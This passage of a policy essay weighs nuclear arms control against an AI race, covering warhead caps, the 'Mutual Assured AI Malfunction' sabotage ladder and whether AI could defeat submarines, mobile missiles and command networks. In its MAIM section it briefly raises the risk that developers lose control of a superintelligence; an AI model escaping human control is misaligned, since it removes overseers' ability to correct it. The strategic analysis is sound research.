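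Under a cap like New START's, the United States would have 1,550 deployed warheads, and Russia and China together might have about 3,000. (This overstates the gap somewhat, because China would probably keep some of its warheads in storage.)

How much this matters depends on what the United States wants its weapons for. If it wants only to retaliate, it does not have to match its rivals' combined total, although a larger combined force could destroy more American weapons in a first strike. It needs many more warheads if it also wants to destroy both rivals' weapons before they can be launched, which strategists call damage limitation. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the United States should give this aim less weight and seek a cap with both countries, because China's economic and technological strength would make it a difficult opponent in an arms race.

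AI somewhat strengthens the government's position. A treaty with Russia alone would also limit the warheads that the United States can aim at China, and the US lead in AI over China is smaller and less certain than its lead over Russia.

China has not agreed to negotiate limits. Kroenig and Marine accept that an agreement is unlikely soon but think negotiating could still serve US interests (Atlantic Council, *Marine published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026). Thomas Countryman, who chairs the Arms Control Association's board, supports bringing China in, but warned in February that making three-way talks a precondition could become an excuse for doing nothing with Russia.

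Two proposals offer ways around the precondition. Kimball's December editorial for the Arms Control Association proposes that all five recognised nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. Lewis proposes a pledge that would include China from the start, with China, Russia and the United States each staying below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. By his estimate, China would have about 642 even if it loaded every launcher it has, so it could sign without giving anything up. He cites a partial precedent from late 2009, when the original START treaty was about to expire and the White House proposed a short political pledge not to build beyond its limits. Russia refused, partly because only a ratified treaty could admit foreign inspectors, but a pledge that relies on satellites would not have this problem.

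### Arms control as a way to compete

Some people who want the United States to stay ahead see treaties as a way to do so. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, points out that great powers have often used arms control to lock in their advantages. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Williams (2026), in *Trilateral "Denuclearization"*, urged Washington to use the talks to "out-compete Beijing and Moscow in nuclear diplomacy".

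Péczeli agrees with Dodge and Hochberg that AI is mostly unsuited to counting rules and inspections, but she concludes that governments should restrict its most dangerous uses rather than its development. For example, they could promise not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear command systems. This would be hard to verify, so she would back the promise with a threat to respond in kind. Trump and Xi have since endorsed a rule of this general type. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither country would have to slow its AI programme to comply.

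Péczeli thinks the easiest agreements cover weapons that a government has already decided not to build. For instance, the United States has no plans to put nuclear warheads on its hypersonic missiles, and a treaty could discourage other countries from doing so. In this form of competitive arms control, the leader gives up nothing it wants. Such a treaty would not help a lagging country that is worried about its missile trucks.

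Each side is ahead in something, which might allow a more useful bargain. Péczeli observes that Russia and China have shown they can expand their nuclear forces quickly, while the United States is struggling to maintain its own. The United States has a clear advantage in the advanced chips that AI needs. A country that leads in AI but builds warheads slowly has some reason to want a cap on warheads, and might offer restraint in missile defence or in certain uses of AI to get one.

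Péczeli also considers building up an advantage first and negotiating afterwards. This might let the United States dictate terms, but she notes that voters and legislators may not want to pay for an advantage whose only purpose is to be bargained away. The drawback of negotiating now is that Russia and China are unlikely to sign while they think they can outcompete the United States. The United States also has little reason to sign if its lead in AI makes it confident of winning. Péczeli recommends a middle course of offering proposals backed by enough military strength to make rivals take them seriously.

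### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival would not let the leader race to a decisive strategic advantage. They consider a proposed American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence in a desert compound. In their view, satellites would easily spot the compound, its staff would include many Chinese nationals, and China would have strong reason to stop the project because it might succeed or the Americans might lose control of what they built.

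They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Any state that makes a bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies read developers' messages and gain access to their devices and buildings.
2. Agents or hackers secretly steal models, spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
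3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike data centres or power plants with missiles or other weapons.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centres at once, or to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that physical attacks would be necessary. They also think the leader could not easily protect itself, because above-ground data centres cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

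Their main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Suppose one system could do world-class research at 100 times human speed, and a company ran 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year, and a small lead could become a decisive one.

The threat can work only if the laggard can see that a recursion is beginning or about to begin, and can distinguish that project from a data centre that runs ordinary commercial services. The leader must also know that the laggard is able and willing to attack, and must recognise a limited attack as limited. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore add inspections, discussions of the escalation ladder, and data centres built far from cities. They also want formal understandings that neither side will fortify its data centres, much as the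 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences.

A stable version of MAIM would involve a lot of arms control. Hendrycks and colleagues think that agreements would be worthless without a threat of force, and that fear of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections. They hope the standoff would eventually end in a slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence, with the benefits shared.

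For a nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI, a successful threat of sabotage would serve part of a treaty's purpose by limiting how strong the leader could become. But it would leave a large gap. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways AI might defeat a nuclear deterrent, including sensors that reveal submarines and systems that locate every mobile launcher. A leader might make progress on both by gradually improving its software, without ever starting a recursion in which AI develops better AI. The lagging state could then lose much of its ability to retaliate without ever seeing the event that was supposed to trigger sabotage.

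### Would the threat work?

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to several critics, including Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, who argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged, since either way it has no project. If so, a state with any chance of succeeding should try. For example, if success is worth 10 and stopping is worth nothing, a state with a 10% chance of success will race unless sabotage would leave it at least 1.1 worse off than stopping.

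Hendrycks and Khoja reply that racing under threat would be expensive, because the racing state would have to protect itself against attacks that might never come. If it did so and refused all demands for transparency, its rivals would know what it intended and could consider harsher measures. They also think the threat would be useful even if it only slowed the race or steered developers away from the riskiest methods. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the threat depend on the upper steps of the escalation ladder, where the danger of war is greatest.

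Critics also say that MAIM lacks clear red lines, meaning thresholds that would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is one, and that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. The United States, for example, has never specified exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has tested the limit. Another objection is that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. They add that early, limited attacks would show the leader where the line is.

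That last point is hard to reconcile with the lower steps of the ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert attacks partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so the leader may not notice the interference. An attack that passes for an ordinary fault delays the project, but the leader learns nothing from it about the laggard's red lines. To communicate them, the laggard has to let the leader know there was an attack, which raises the risk of retaliation.

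Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He gives about a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives about a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold. The estimates are personal guesses, but they show that an argument can be more likely to fail than to hold even when each step is plausible.

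Delaney's main doubts concern the middle step. China may hold back because it fears escalation or expects to catch up by copying American models. The United States could also expand its computing power and training runs gradually, so that no single increase seemed worth a war. He suggests that Russia might be more willing to attack than China because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say a country like Russia might even prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

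Washington and Beijing at least have a possible place to discuss red lines. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

### Restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr objects to the whole approach of threatening sabotage. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, or that its intelligence would be good enough to justify a war. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", as he and two colleagues put it earlier, and might attack by mistake.

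He also thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM would keep each side permanently ready to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, but argue that the pressure to attack comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposals.

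Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would watch the other closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, each would hide, disperse and protect its AI infrastructure and make the rest of society harder to disrupt.

The two plans conflict over protecting data centres. Mazarr thinks protection calms both sides because an attack would achieve less. Hendrycks and colleagues think it could alarm a rival, because a state that fortifies its data centres may be preparing to race. Which effect is stronger depends on what the rival fears. Protection on both sides should reassure a rival that mainly fears an attack on its own AI. But if the rival mainly fears that the leader will become unstoppable, the leader's protection takes away its last means of preventing that. A nuclear-armed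 state that is behind in AI and doubts its missiles will survive an attack is more likely to have the second fear, and a promise not to attack its data centres would do little to ease it.

### How large and lasting the lead must be

Refusing limits makes most sense if the lead is large and will last. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control over key AI inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and they think the longer figure would require strict controls. Over fifteen years, as long as New START was in force, an advantage with a five-year half-life would shrink to an eighth, and one with a ten-year half-life to about a third. Unless moving fast creates new advantages as the old ones fade, a leader that refuses to negotiate now will have less to bargain with later. Péczeli's option of building strength before negotiating requires a lead that lasts through both the build-up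 and the talks and is large enough to convince rivals they cannot win.

Sabotage requires a lead that would become decisive if left alone but is still modest when the laggard has to act, so that the laggard can see the leader's project and reach it. If the lead becomes decisive within days, the laggard will notice too late, and if that takes many years, the laggard can probably keep up by copying and has no need to attack. Delaney and the defenders of MAIM both have in mind a transition that takes somewhere between months and years.

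Mazarr assumes no lead will become decisive, because AI will advance in many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, and its discoveries will take years to turn into weapons and goods. He concedes this could change if a single threshold made one side fear strategic defeat.

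## Whether an AI lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Like Mazarr, several specialists in nuclear strategy doubt that an AI lead would become decisive. They expect the retaliatory forces of the side that lags in AI to survive most of what AI can do to them. If they are right, the laggard can accept limits without depending on the leader's restraint for its survival, and negotiators can work on terms much like New START's. Otherwise, a cap on warheads might stop the laggard from building more of them when it has no other way to strengthen its deterrent.

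### Two forecasts

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, that nuclear deterrence would survive a rival's lead in AI. They repeated the argument in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit with a podcast on global risks.

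They accept that AI would help with every part of a disarming strike, but doubt that it would help enough. The attacker has to find or disable almost every weapon at the same moment and cannot rehearse, while the defender can respond with measures as simple as netting over roads. They argue that as long as some retaliation is likely, even enormous wealth gives a country limited power over a nuclear rival. The US economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has little leverage over Moscow on matters Russia considers vital.

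Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on the nuclear balance. But he points out that many of the alarming scenarios require armed forces to trust unreliable software with their most dangerous weapons, when they generally want systems that work. He also expects governments that feel sure of their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI.

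The opposing view predates the current AI boom. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that accurate missiles and better sensors were already making nuclear forces vulnerable. States had protected their weapons by hardening them, hiding them or owning a lot of them. Missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy hardened sites, sensors were getting better at finding hidden weapons, and cuts since the Cold War had left fewer targets to destroy.

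In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that an AI lead could threaten deterrence mainly by lowering the cost of a disarming strike. Most of what such a strike requires, such as radar satellites covering the whole planet or tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, is physically possible but has always been too expensive. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading side could then afford all of it, while the other side would still pay the old prices for its countermeasures. The forecast requires only AI that can do most engineering and office work, not superintelligence.

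Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, take neither side. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) They think that whether AGI breaks deterrence matters more than who builds it first. They suspect that nuclear arsenals may hold up well because the technology is so old that the weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. But they warn that the leader would gain a great deal even if deterrence held. Nuclear threats are credible only when a country's survival is at stake, so a state with much better conventional forces could win wars over third countries, and a laggard could lose much of its influence even if its nuclear forces were safe.

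### How near to perfect a first strike must be

Suppose the side behind in AI has 100 missile launchers, and the attacker has the same probability of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The probability that it destroys all of them is that number raised to the power of 100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
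| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 nuclear weapons to escape retaliation, and each strike independently has a 95% chance of success. The attacker then has less than a 1% chance of destroying them all. To raise that chance to 90%, it has to cut the failure rate of each strike by a factor of fifty, from 5% to 0.1%.

Attackers have already improved this much against silos. A warhead from a US submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary of their article. If warheads succeed or fail independently, an attacker would have needed 49 of them in 1985 to be 99% sure of destroying one silo, but only two in 2017. To attack 200 silos, it would have needed 9,800 warheads in 1985 and 400 in 2017, which is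 well under New START's old limit of 1,550. Even then, two of the 200 silos would survive on average. AI adds little here, because satellites found the silos long ago. A country that is behind in AI and wants to be sure of retaliating therefore has to launch its silo-based missiles before the attack lands, or rely on forces that can hide.

The table's figures also hold only if launchers survive or fail independently, but in practice they depend on the same command network. Suppose a cyberattack has a 30% chance of disabling that network, so that no surviving launcher receives an order. With a 95% success rate against each launcher, the chance of no retaliation rises from 0.6% to about 30%. The average number of launchers able to fire falls only from 5 to 3.5, so an analyst who looked only at averages would miss most of the danger.

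Shared failures can ruin the attacker's plan too. Suppose the attacker's software finds 99.9% of launchers in every test, but there is a 10% chance that the defender has a new kind of camouflage that hides half the force. The chance of destroying every launcher falls only from 90% to 81%, but if the camouflage exists, about 50 launchers survive. Past tests cannot reveal this risk because the attacker has never encountered the camouflage.

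### Finding submarines

Missile submarines on patrol are the hardest targets, and a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies search mainly by sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

AI could combine faint signs of a submarine from several kinds of sensor. Sonar picks up sound, magnetic detectors respond to a steel hull nearby, and satellite radar can sometimes detect a wake on the surface. AI could also steer large numbers of underwater drones.

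*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains why better software can improve submarine detection only to a limited extent. A search system has to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a signal is a submarine or background noise. At a million decisions an hour, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce 100 false alarms every hour. Operators can make the software less sensitive, but then it misses the quietest submarines. They can also collect more data before deciding, but this takes more time or longer rows of underwater microphones, and the sea distorts sound in ways that limit the benefit.

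The target also moves during the search and may enter an area that the searcher has just left. In the standard formula for a random search, the chance of detection is 1 − *e*^(−*n*), where *n* is the number of times the searcher has covered an area equal to the whole zone. Covering that area once gives a 63% chance, and covering it three times gives 95%. Active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound, can find quieter submarines, but a submarine can usually detect the pulses from much further away and avoid them.

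*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) reviews technologies that might expose submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without transmitting, improved detection, and the improvement was gradual. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Stefanick expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years.

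Pimpale is more optimistic about the attacker's chances. A large constellation of radar satellites would look for wakes, satellites with lasers would detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow the ones they found. The radar is the weak point, because Stefanick found no available evidence that it can reliably find a missile submarine moving slowly at great depth in the open ocean. Making satellites cheaper would not help if they cannot detect such a submarine.

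David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, also thinks that AI and new sensors will leave submarines few places to hide. The South China Morning Post reported a Chinese study in which an AI-driven hunting system cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5%. DW cautions that such announcements can serve as psychological warfare. Even if the figure is right, an attacker facing ten submarines at sea would have a 40% chance of missing at least one.

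An attacker's chance of finding every submarine depends heavily on how many are at sea. In peacetime most are in port, where they are easy to find. If the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each submarine on patrol, it has a 35% chance of finding them all when ten are on patrol and a 66% chance when four are. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. The defender can respond by keeping more submarines on patrol.

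Geography also makes some laggards more vulnerable than others. American submarines can sail directly into tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese boats have to pass near US allies to get there, so they mostly stay close to home in bastions that their own aircraft, ships and mines protect. Lieber and Press write that the United States at times followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, though Winter-Levy says it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. Russian submarines have since become much quieter, and the US Navy has cut the attack submarines that hunt them from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. Stefanick expects new sensors to help the defender first, because a country can install and maintain them more easily in its own waters than off a distant enemy's coast.

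### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, and AI probably helps more with finding these launchers than with finding submarines. The United States collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Launchers appear in public parades, so programmers have plenty of pictures to train software to recognise them. Radar satellites can also take images at night and through cloud, both of which used to hide launchers.

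To destroy a truck, however, the attacker needs to know where it will be when the warhead arrives. Horowitz points out that the launcher may drive away while the attacker passes on its location and sends a weapon. A truck that travels at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, so after ten minutes it is only about 310 square kilometres, and the attacker needs far fewer warheads to cover it. Roads and terrain limit where the truck can go, which shrinks the area further.

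AI that speeds up analysis could therefore matter a lot, but the attacker has to keep tracking every mobile launcher at once, across a very large country. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald modelled how an attacker might combine several kinds of remote sensor, including space-based radar. He found that simple changes in how crews operate can easily keep launchers survivable today, and that technical countermeasures, some already in use, could do so into the near future. Defenders can use netting, tunnels and decoys, or attack the satellites in a crisis.

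AI may also help the defender hide. Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation argues that it could make military deception more effective, acting as what Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* calls a "fog of war machine". The Modern War Institute at West Point gives examples such as fake objects inserted into satellite images and underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. The institute expects any lead in this contest between hiding and detection to be brief and hard to measure at the time.

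Mobile launchers, like submarines, are far more vulnerable at base than when dispersed. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons during peacetime, where they are as easy to find as silos. MacDonald's countermeasures protect only crews that have already dispersed. A surprise attack would have to reach the launchers before then, so much depends on whether the laggard gets a warning and acts on it.

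### Intercepting the missiles that survive

Missile defences can make up for an imperfect first strike. In the earlier example of 100 launchers and a 95% success rate, if each surviving launcher fires one warhead and the attacker's defences stop 90% of them, the chance that nothing lands rises from 0.6% to about 61%. Pimpale considers missile defence the part that makes the scheme workable.

Current missile defences are far from able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and each has a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could stop about 96% of them, but it would run out after eleven warheads. Decoys would use up interceptors faster, and a decoy that fools one interceptor may also fool all the others.

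AI could predict a missile's path sooner. But it would need good data on the enemy's decoys to pick out the real warheads, and the enemy can hide that data or run misleading tests. The defence also has less than thirty minutes to find and hit objects travelling at about twenty times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says the missile-defence system now under discussion in Washington could cost around $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

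Pimpale's answer is to mass-produce cheap interceptors, with thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. So many are needed in orbit partly because, at any moment, most would be over the wrong part of the Earth. In Pimpale's illustration, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so the side building missiles wins the spending race. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the side building interceptors would have the advantage.

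The evidence for such a large fall in costs is thin. Pimpale uses the accounts of two US launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They devote 28–48% of their spending to research and development and another 21–22% to sales and administration, and AI might do most of this work. The remaining 31–51% goes to materials, components, technicians and some engineers. Even if research, development, sales and administration cost nothing, total costs would fall only to about a third to a half of their present level. In Pimpale's illustration, they have to fall to a tenth before an interceptor costs no more than a missile.

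Reaching that point would also require much cheaper components. Pimpale thinks this is possible, citing star trackers, which measure a satellite's orientation. One can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Paperwork and security also add heavily to the cost of military equipment, and AI might reduce those costs. A tenfold fall in cost is therefore possible, but it depends on savings throughout the supply chain that nobody has yet demonstrated.

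Even a perfect missile defence would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, and a desperate government could try to smuggle a bomb into an enemy port.

### Disabling command and communications

Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way AI might weaken a command network, and the hardest to assess. Even if intruders could not block launch orders altogether, they might delay a response long enough for other forces to find launchers and submarines.

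Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to give an attacker outright control of these systems, but could find flaws that let the attacker confuse the defender. Anthropic's Mythos model has already shown how well AI can find vulnerabilities in software. Even a short delay in the defender's response could be enough, because a missile fired on a low path from a submarine near the coast can travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, while a country's leaders would need at least fifteen minutes to assess the warning and order a launch.

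Better software would not help an attacker overcome some of the protections of a nuclear command system. Some bunkers are about 700 metres underground and would survive a direct hit even if the attacker knew exactly where they were. Aircraft can carry command posts, and the curve of the Earth limits how far away radar can track those aircraft. The US command network has more than 150 separate systems by Lalwani's count, and more than 250 according to the Modern War Institute, many of them with different equipment and radio frequencies.

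The attacker also has to stay undetected in the network, possibly for years, and discovery could start a nuclear crisis. It cannot test its malware on the real target, so it has to build a model of a system whose details are secret. The defender can use its own AI to look for the flaws the attacker would exploit, though it may find them later than the attacker does if it lags in AI.

Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the captain to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority downwards if it detected an attack and the general staff did not respond. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. These arrangements make a strike on the command network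 less useful but raise the risk of an accidental launch.

A successful attack on a command network would have a larger effect than any gain in tracking, because it could disable many weapons at once. There is very little public evidence about how likely a successful attack is. Of the four routes, this is the one where people who expect deterrence to survive have the least evidence for their confidence.

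### AI-aided targeting in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best recent evidence that AI can help armed forces process targets at great speed. Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the US company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, though the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). If the press reports are right, the strike shows that a faster system working from old data will just hit the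 wrong target sooner. The same problem could affect strikes on mobile missiles, because data on a missile truck can be out of date within minutes.

The campaign shows much less about hidden nuclear forces. The success of a disarming strike depends on the share of targets the attacker misses, which can't be worked out from a count of targets struck. US forces could also return the next day for anything they had missed, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A thousand targets in a day is an average of about seven every ten minutes, but an attacker trying to disarm Russia or China would have to hit hundreds in roughly ten minutes, some of them underwater.

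### How sure a leader would have to be

Before ordering such an attack, a president would have to believe that the software had found every target. Lalwani doubts that any president would accept this without question, since nobody could test it beforehand. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union and did not use them to disarm it, partly because American leaders did not want to be the aggressors in another war. Pimpale thinks this restraint could weaken as missiles become accurate enough to destroy their targets with very small warheads, which might cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands.

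Governments also disagree about how much retaliation they could bear. Most academics think a strike that destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. US policy has long given some weight to damage limitation, because losing two cities is seen as very different from losing twenty. A government that takes this view might find a 95% success rate useful, at least for making its threats more believable. AI could therefore give the leader more bargaining power even if it never made a first strike safe.

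The danger also depends on how quickly the leader advances relative to the laggard's ability to adapt. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to build the forces for a disarming strike. Physical tests limit how much AI could speed this up. If tests take up a fifth of a ten-year programme, the programme would still take two years even if AI made the rest instantaneous. The laggard would see many of the satellites and interceptors appear during that time.

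Winter-Levy warns that rivals might not notice a sudden improvement in the software that finds launchers in data the leader already collects. They might also not notice that the leader has found a flaw in their command network. Mobile missiles and communications could therefore become vulnerable with little warning, while submarines and the difficulty of missile defence would probably give the laggard more time. A laggard with few submarines on patrol is most at risk. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that very rapid progress in AI could change their conclusion.

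Deterrence also depends on what governments believe. Horowitz describes how people often trust a new technology too much at first and too little later, once it has improved. In the first stage, a leader might overrate its tracking software and attack a force that can still retaliate. A laggard might also overrate the leader's software and conclude that its own forces are vulnerable when they are fairly safe. Uncertainty about whether the software works discourages the leader from attacking, but the laggard still has to plan for the possibility that it does.

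Lieber and Press think this makes further nuclear cuts dangerous, because cuts leave fewer targets while the non-nuclear systems that threaten those targets keep improving. The arithmetic supports this for small forces. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, cutting the laggard's force from 100 launchers to 50 raises the chance that none survives from 37% to 61%. Equal cuts would also shrink the attacker's nuclear force, but not its other means of attack. A laggard could more safely accept a cap near its present numbers than deep cuts, and China, with the smallest arsenal of the three, has particular reason to insist on a cap.

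## What a widening gap costs the side that is behind

A state can keep its second-strike capability and still lose a great deal as its rival pulls ahead in AI. Each year it has less to offer in treaty negotiations, and it has to spend more to be sure that enough of its weapons would survive an attack. It may also decide to keep missiles ready to fire within minutes, and it will probably lose more of the disputes that are too small for a nuclear threat to be believable.

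### The laggard's losses

In the earlier bargaining example, the side that was behind got worse terms as its chances in a war fell. For now, China can still demand large concessions. According to the Arms Control Association, Trump told Fox News on 19 November that China would stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, which is more than half the US stockpile. Trump called this "a hard thing" for him to do. If his account is right, China can demand this much because its build-up worries Washington. The build-up would worry Washington less if AI made Chinese missiles easy to find or intercept.

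The side that is behind also has to spend more to guarantee that it can retaliate. If better tracking halves the share of its warheads that would survive a first strike, it needs twice as many to retaliate on the same scale. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) puts China's stockpile at about 290 warheads in 2019 and 620 today, which amounts to doubling every six and a half years. At that pace, China could offset a survival rate that halved every six or seven years. If the rate halved every two years, China would need almost 20,000 warheads within a decade.

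China could hardly make warheads that fast. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China might have enough fissile material for about 1,000 warheads. Two new reactors, which China describes as civilian, could by some estimates supply more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. Assuming, for illustration, 4 kilograms per warhead, that is enough for about 80 warheads a year. At that rate, going from 1,000 to 2,000 would take about twelve years. Zhang, however, thinks fissile material limits China less than people often assume.

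A quicker solution is to launch on warning, before the attacker's warheads arrive. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) cites the US Defense Department as saying that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. An ICBM takes about half an hour to arrive, so Chinese leaders would have about 25 minutes to confirm the attack and decide. If a missile came from a nearby submarine and took ten minutes, they would have about six. The drawback is that they might launch by mistake. A risk of 0.5% a year would add up to about 7% over fifteen years. A mistaken launch would hurt the side ahead in AI as much as the side behind.

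The leader could also use its advantage without attacking the laggard's nuclear forces. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay first published on Substack, describes a leader that builds up overwhelming conventional strength and then demands one concession at a time. If each demand took 5% of the laggard's remaining influence, no single demand would be worth a nuclear war, but ten would leave it with only 60% of the influence it started with. The leader would also be taking a risk, because nobody can predict which demand a humiliated government will refuse. If each demand carried a 3% risk of nuclear escalation, the total risk over ten demands would be 26%.

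### How far behind China is

In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, trailed the best American models by about eight months. The model was nearly level in mathematics. But it solved only about 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it was also far behind at translating software between programming languages. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 had about twelve times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

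Chinese developers report a smaller gap. In DeepSeek's own tests, its model was about two months behind. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so its figure probably deserves more weight than the companies' own. DW also put the lag at a few months this summer, down from as much as five years.

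The eight-month figure does not measure computing power, which determines how many copies of a model a country can run at once. China could match the best American model and still have too few chips to use it on thousands of engineering or intelligence problems at the same time. DW reports that US companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, while US export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chips.

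Benchmarks also don't measure military power. Armed forces have to integrate AI before it helps them, and they still need weapons that work. China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States, according to a consultancy's report covered in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). Yet, as Kristensen and colleagues note, US intelligence found in early 2024 that corruption had left some of China's new silos with lids that did not open properly.

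### The laggard's choices

The side that is behind has five main ways to respond, and they depend more on how fast the gap is growing than on its current size.

| Option | If the gap grows slowly | If the gap grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a treaty now | Waiting a few years costs little | The best terms may soon disappear |
| Build or hide more weapons | New launchers and tunnels can keep pace | Construction takes longer than the leader's next advance |
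| Launch on warning | Protects silos, at some risk of accidents | Tempting because it is quick, but cyberattacks might disrupt the warning |
| Steal or copy the technology | A lag of some months matters little | The same lag covers much more progress |
| Sabotage or attack early | Hardly worth the danger | Most tempting, while the laggard can still do damage |

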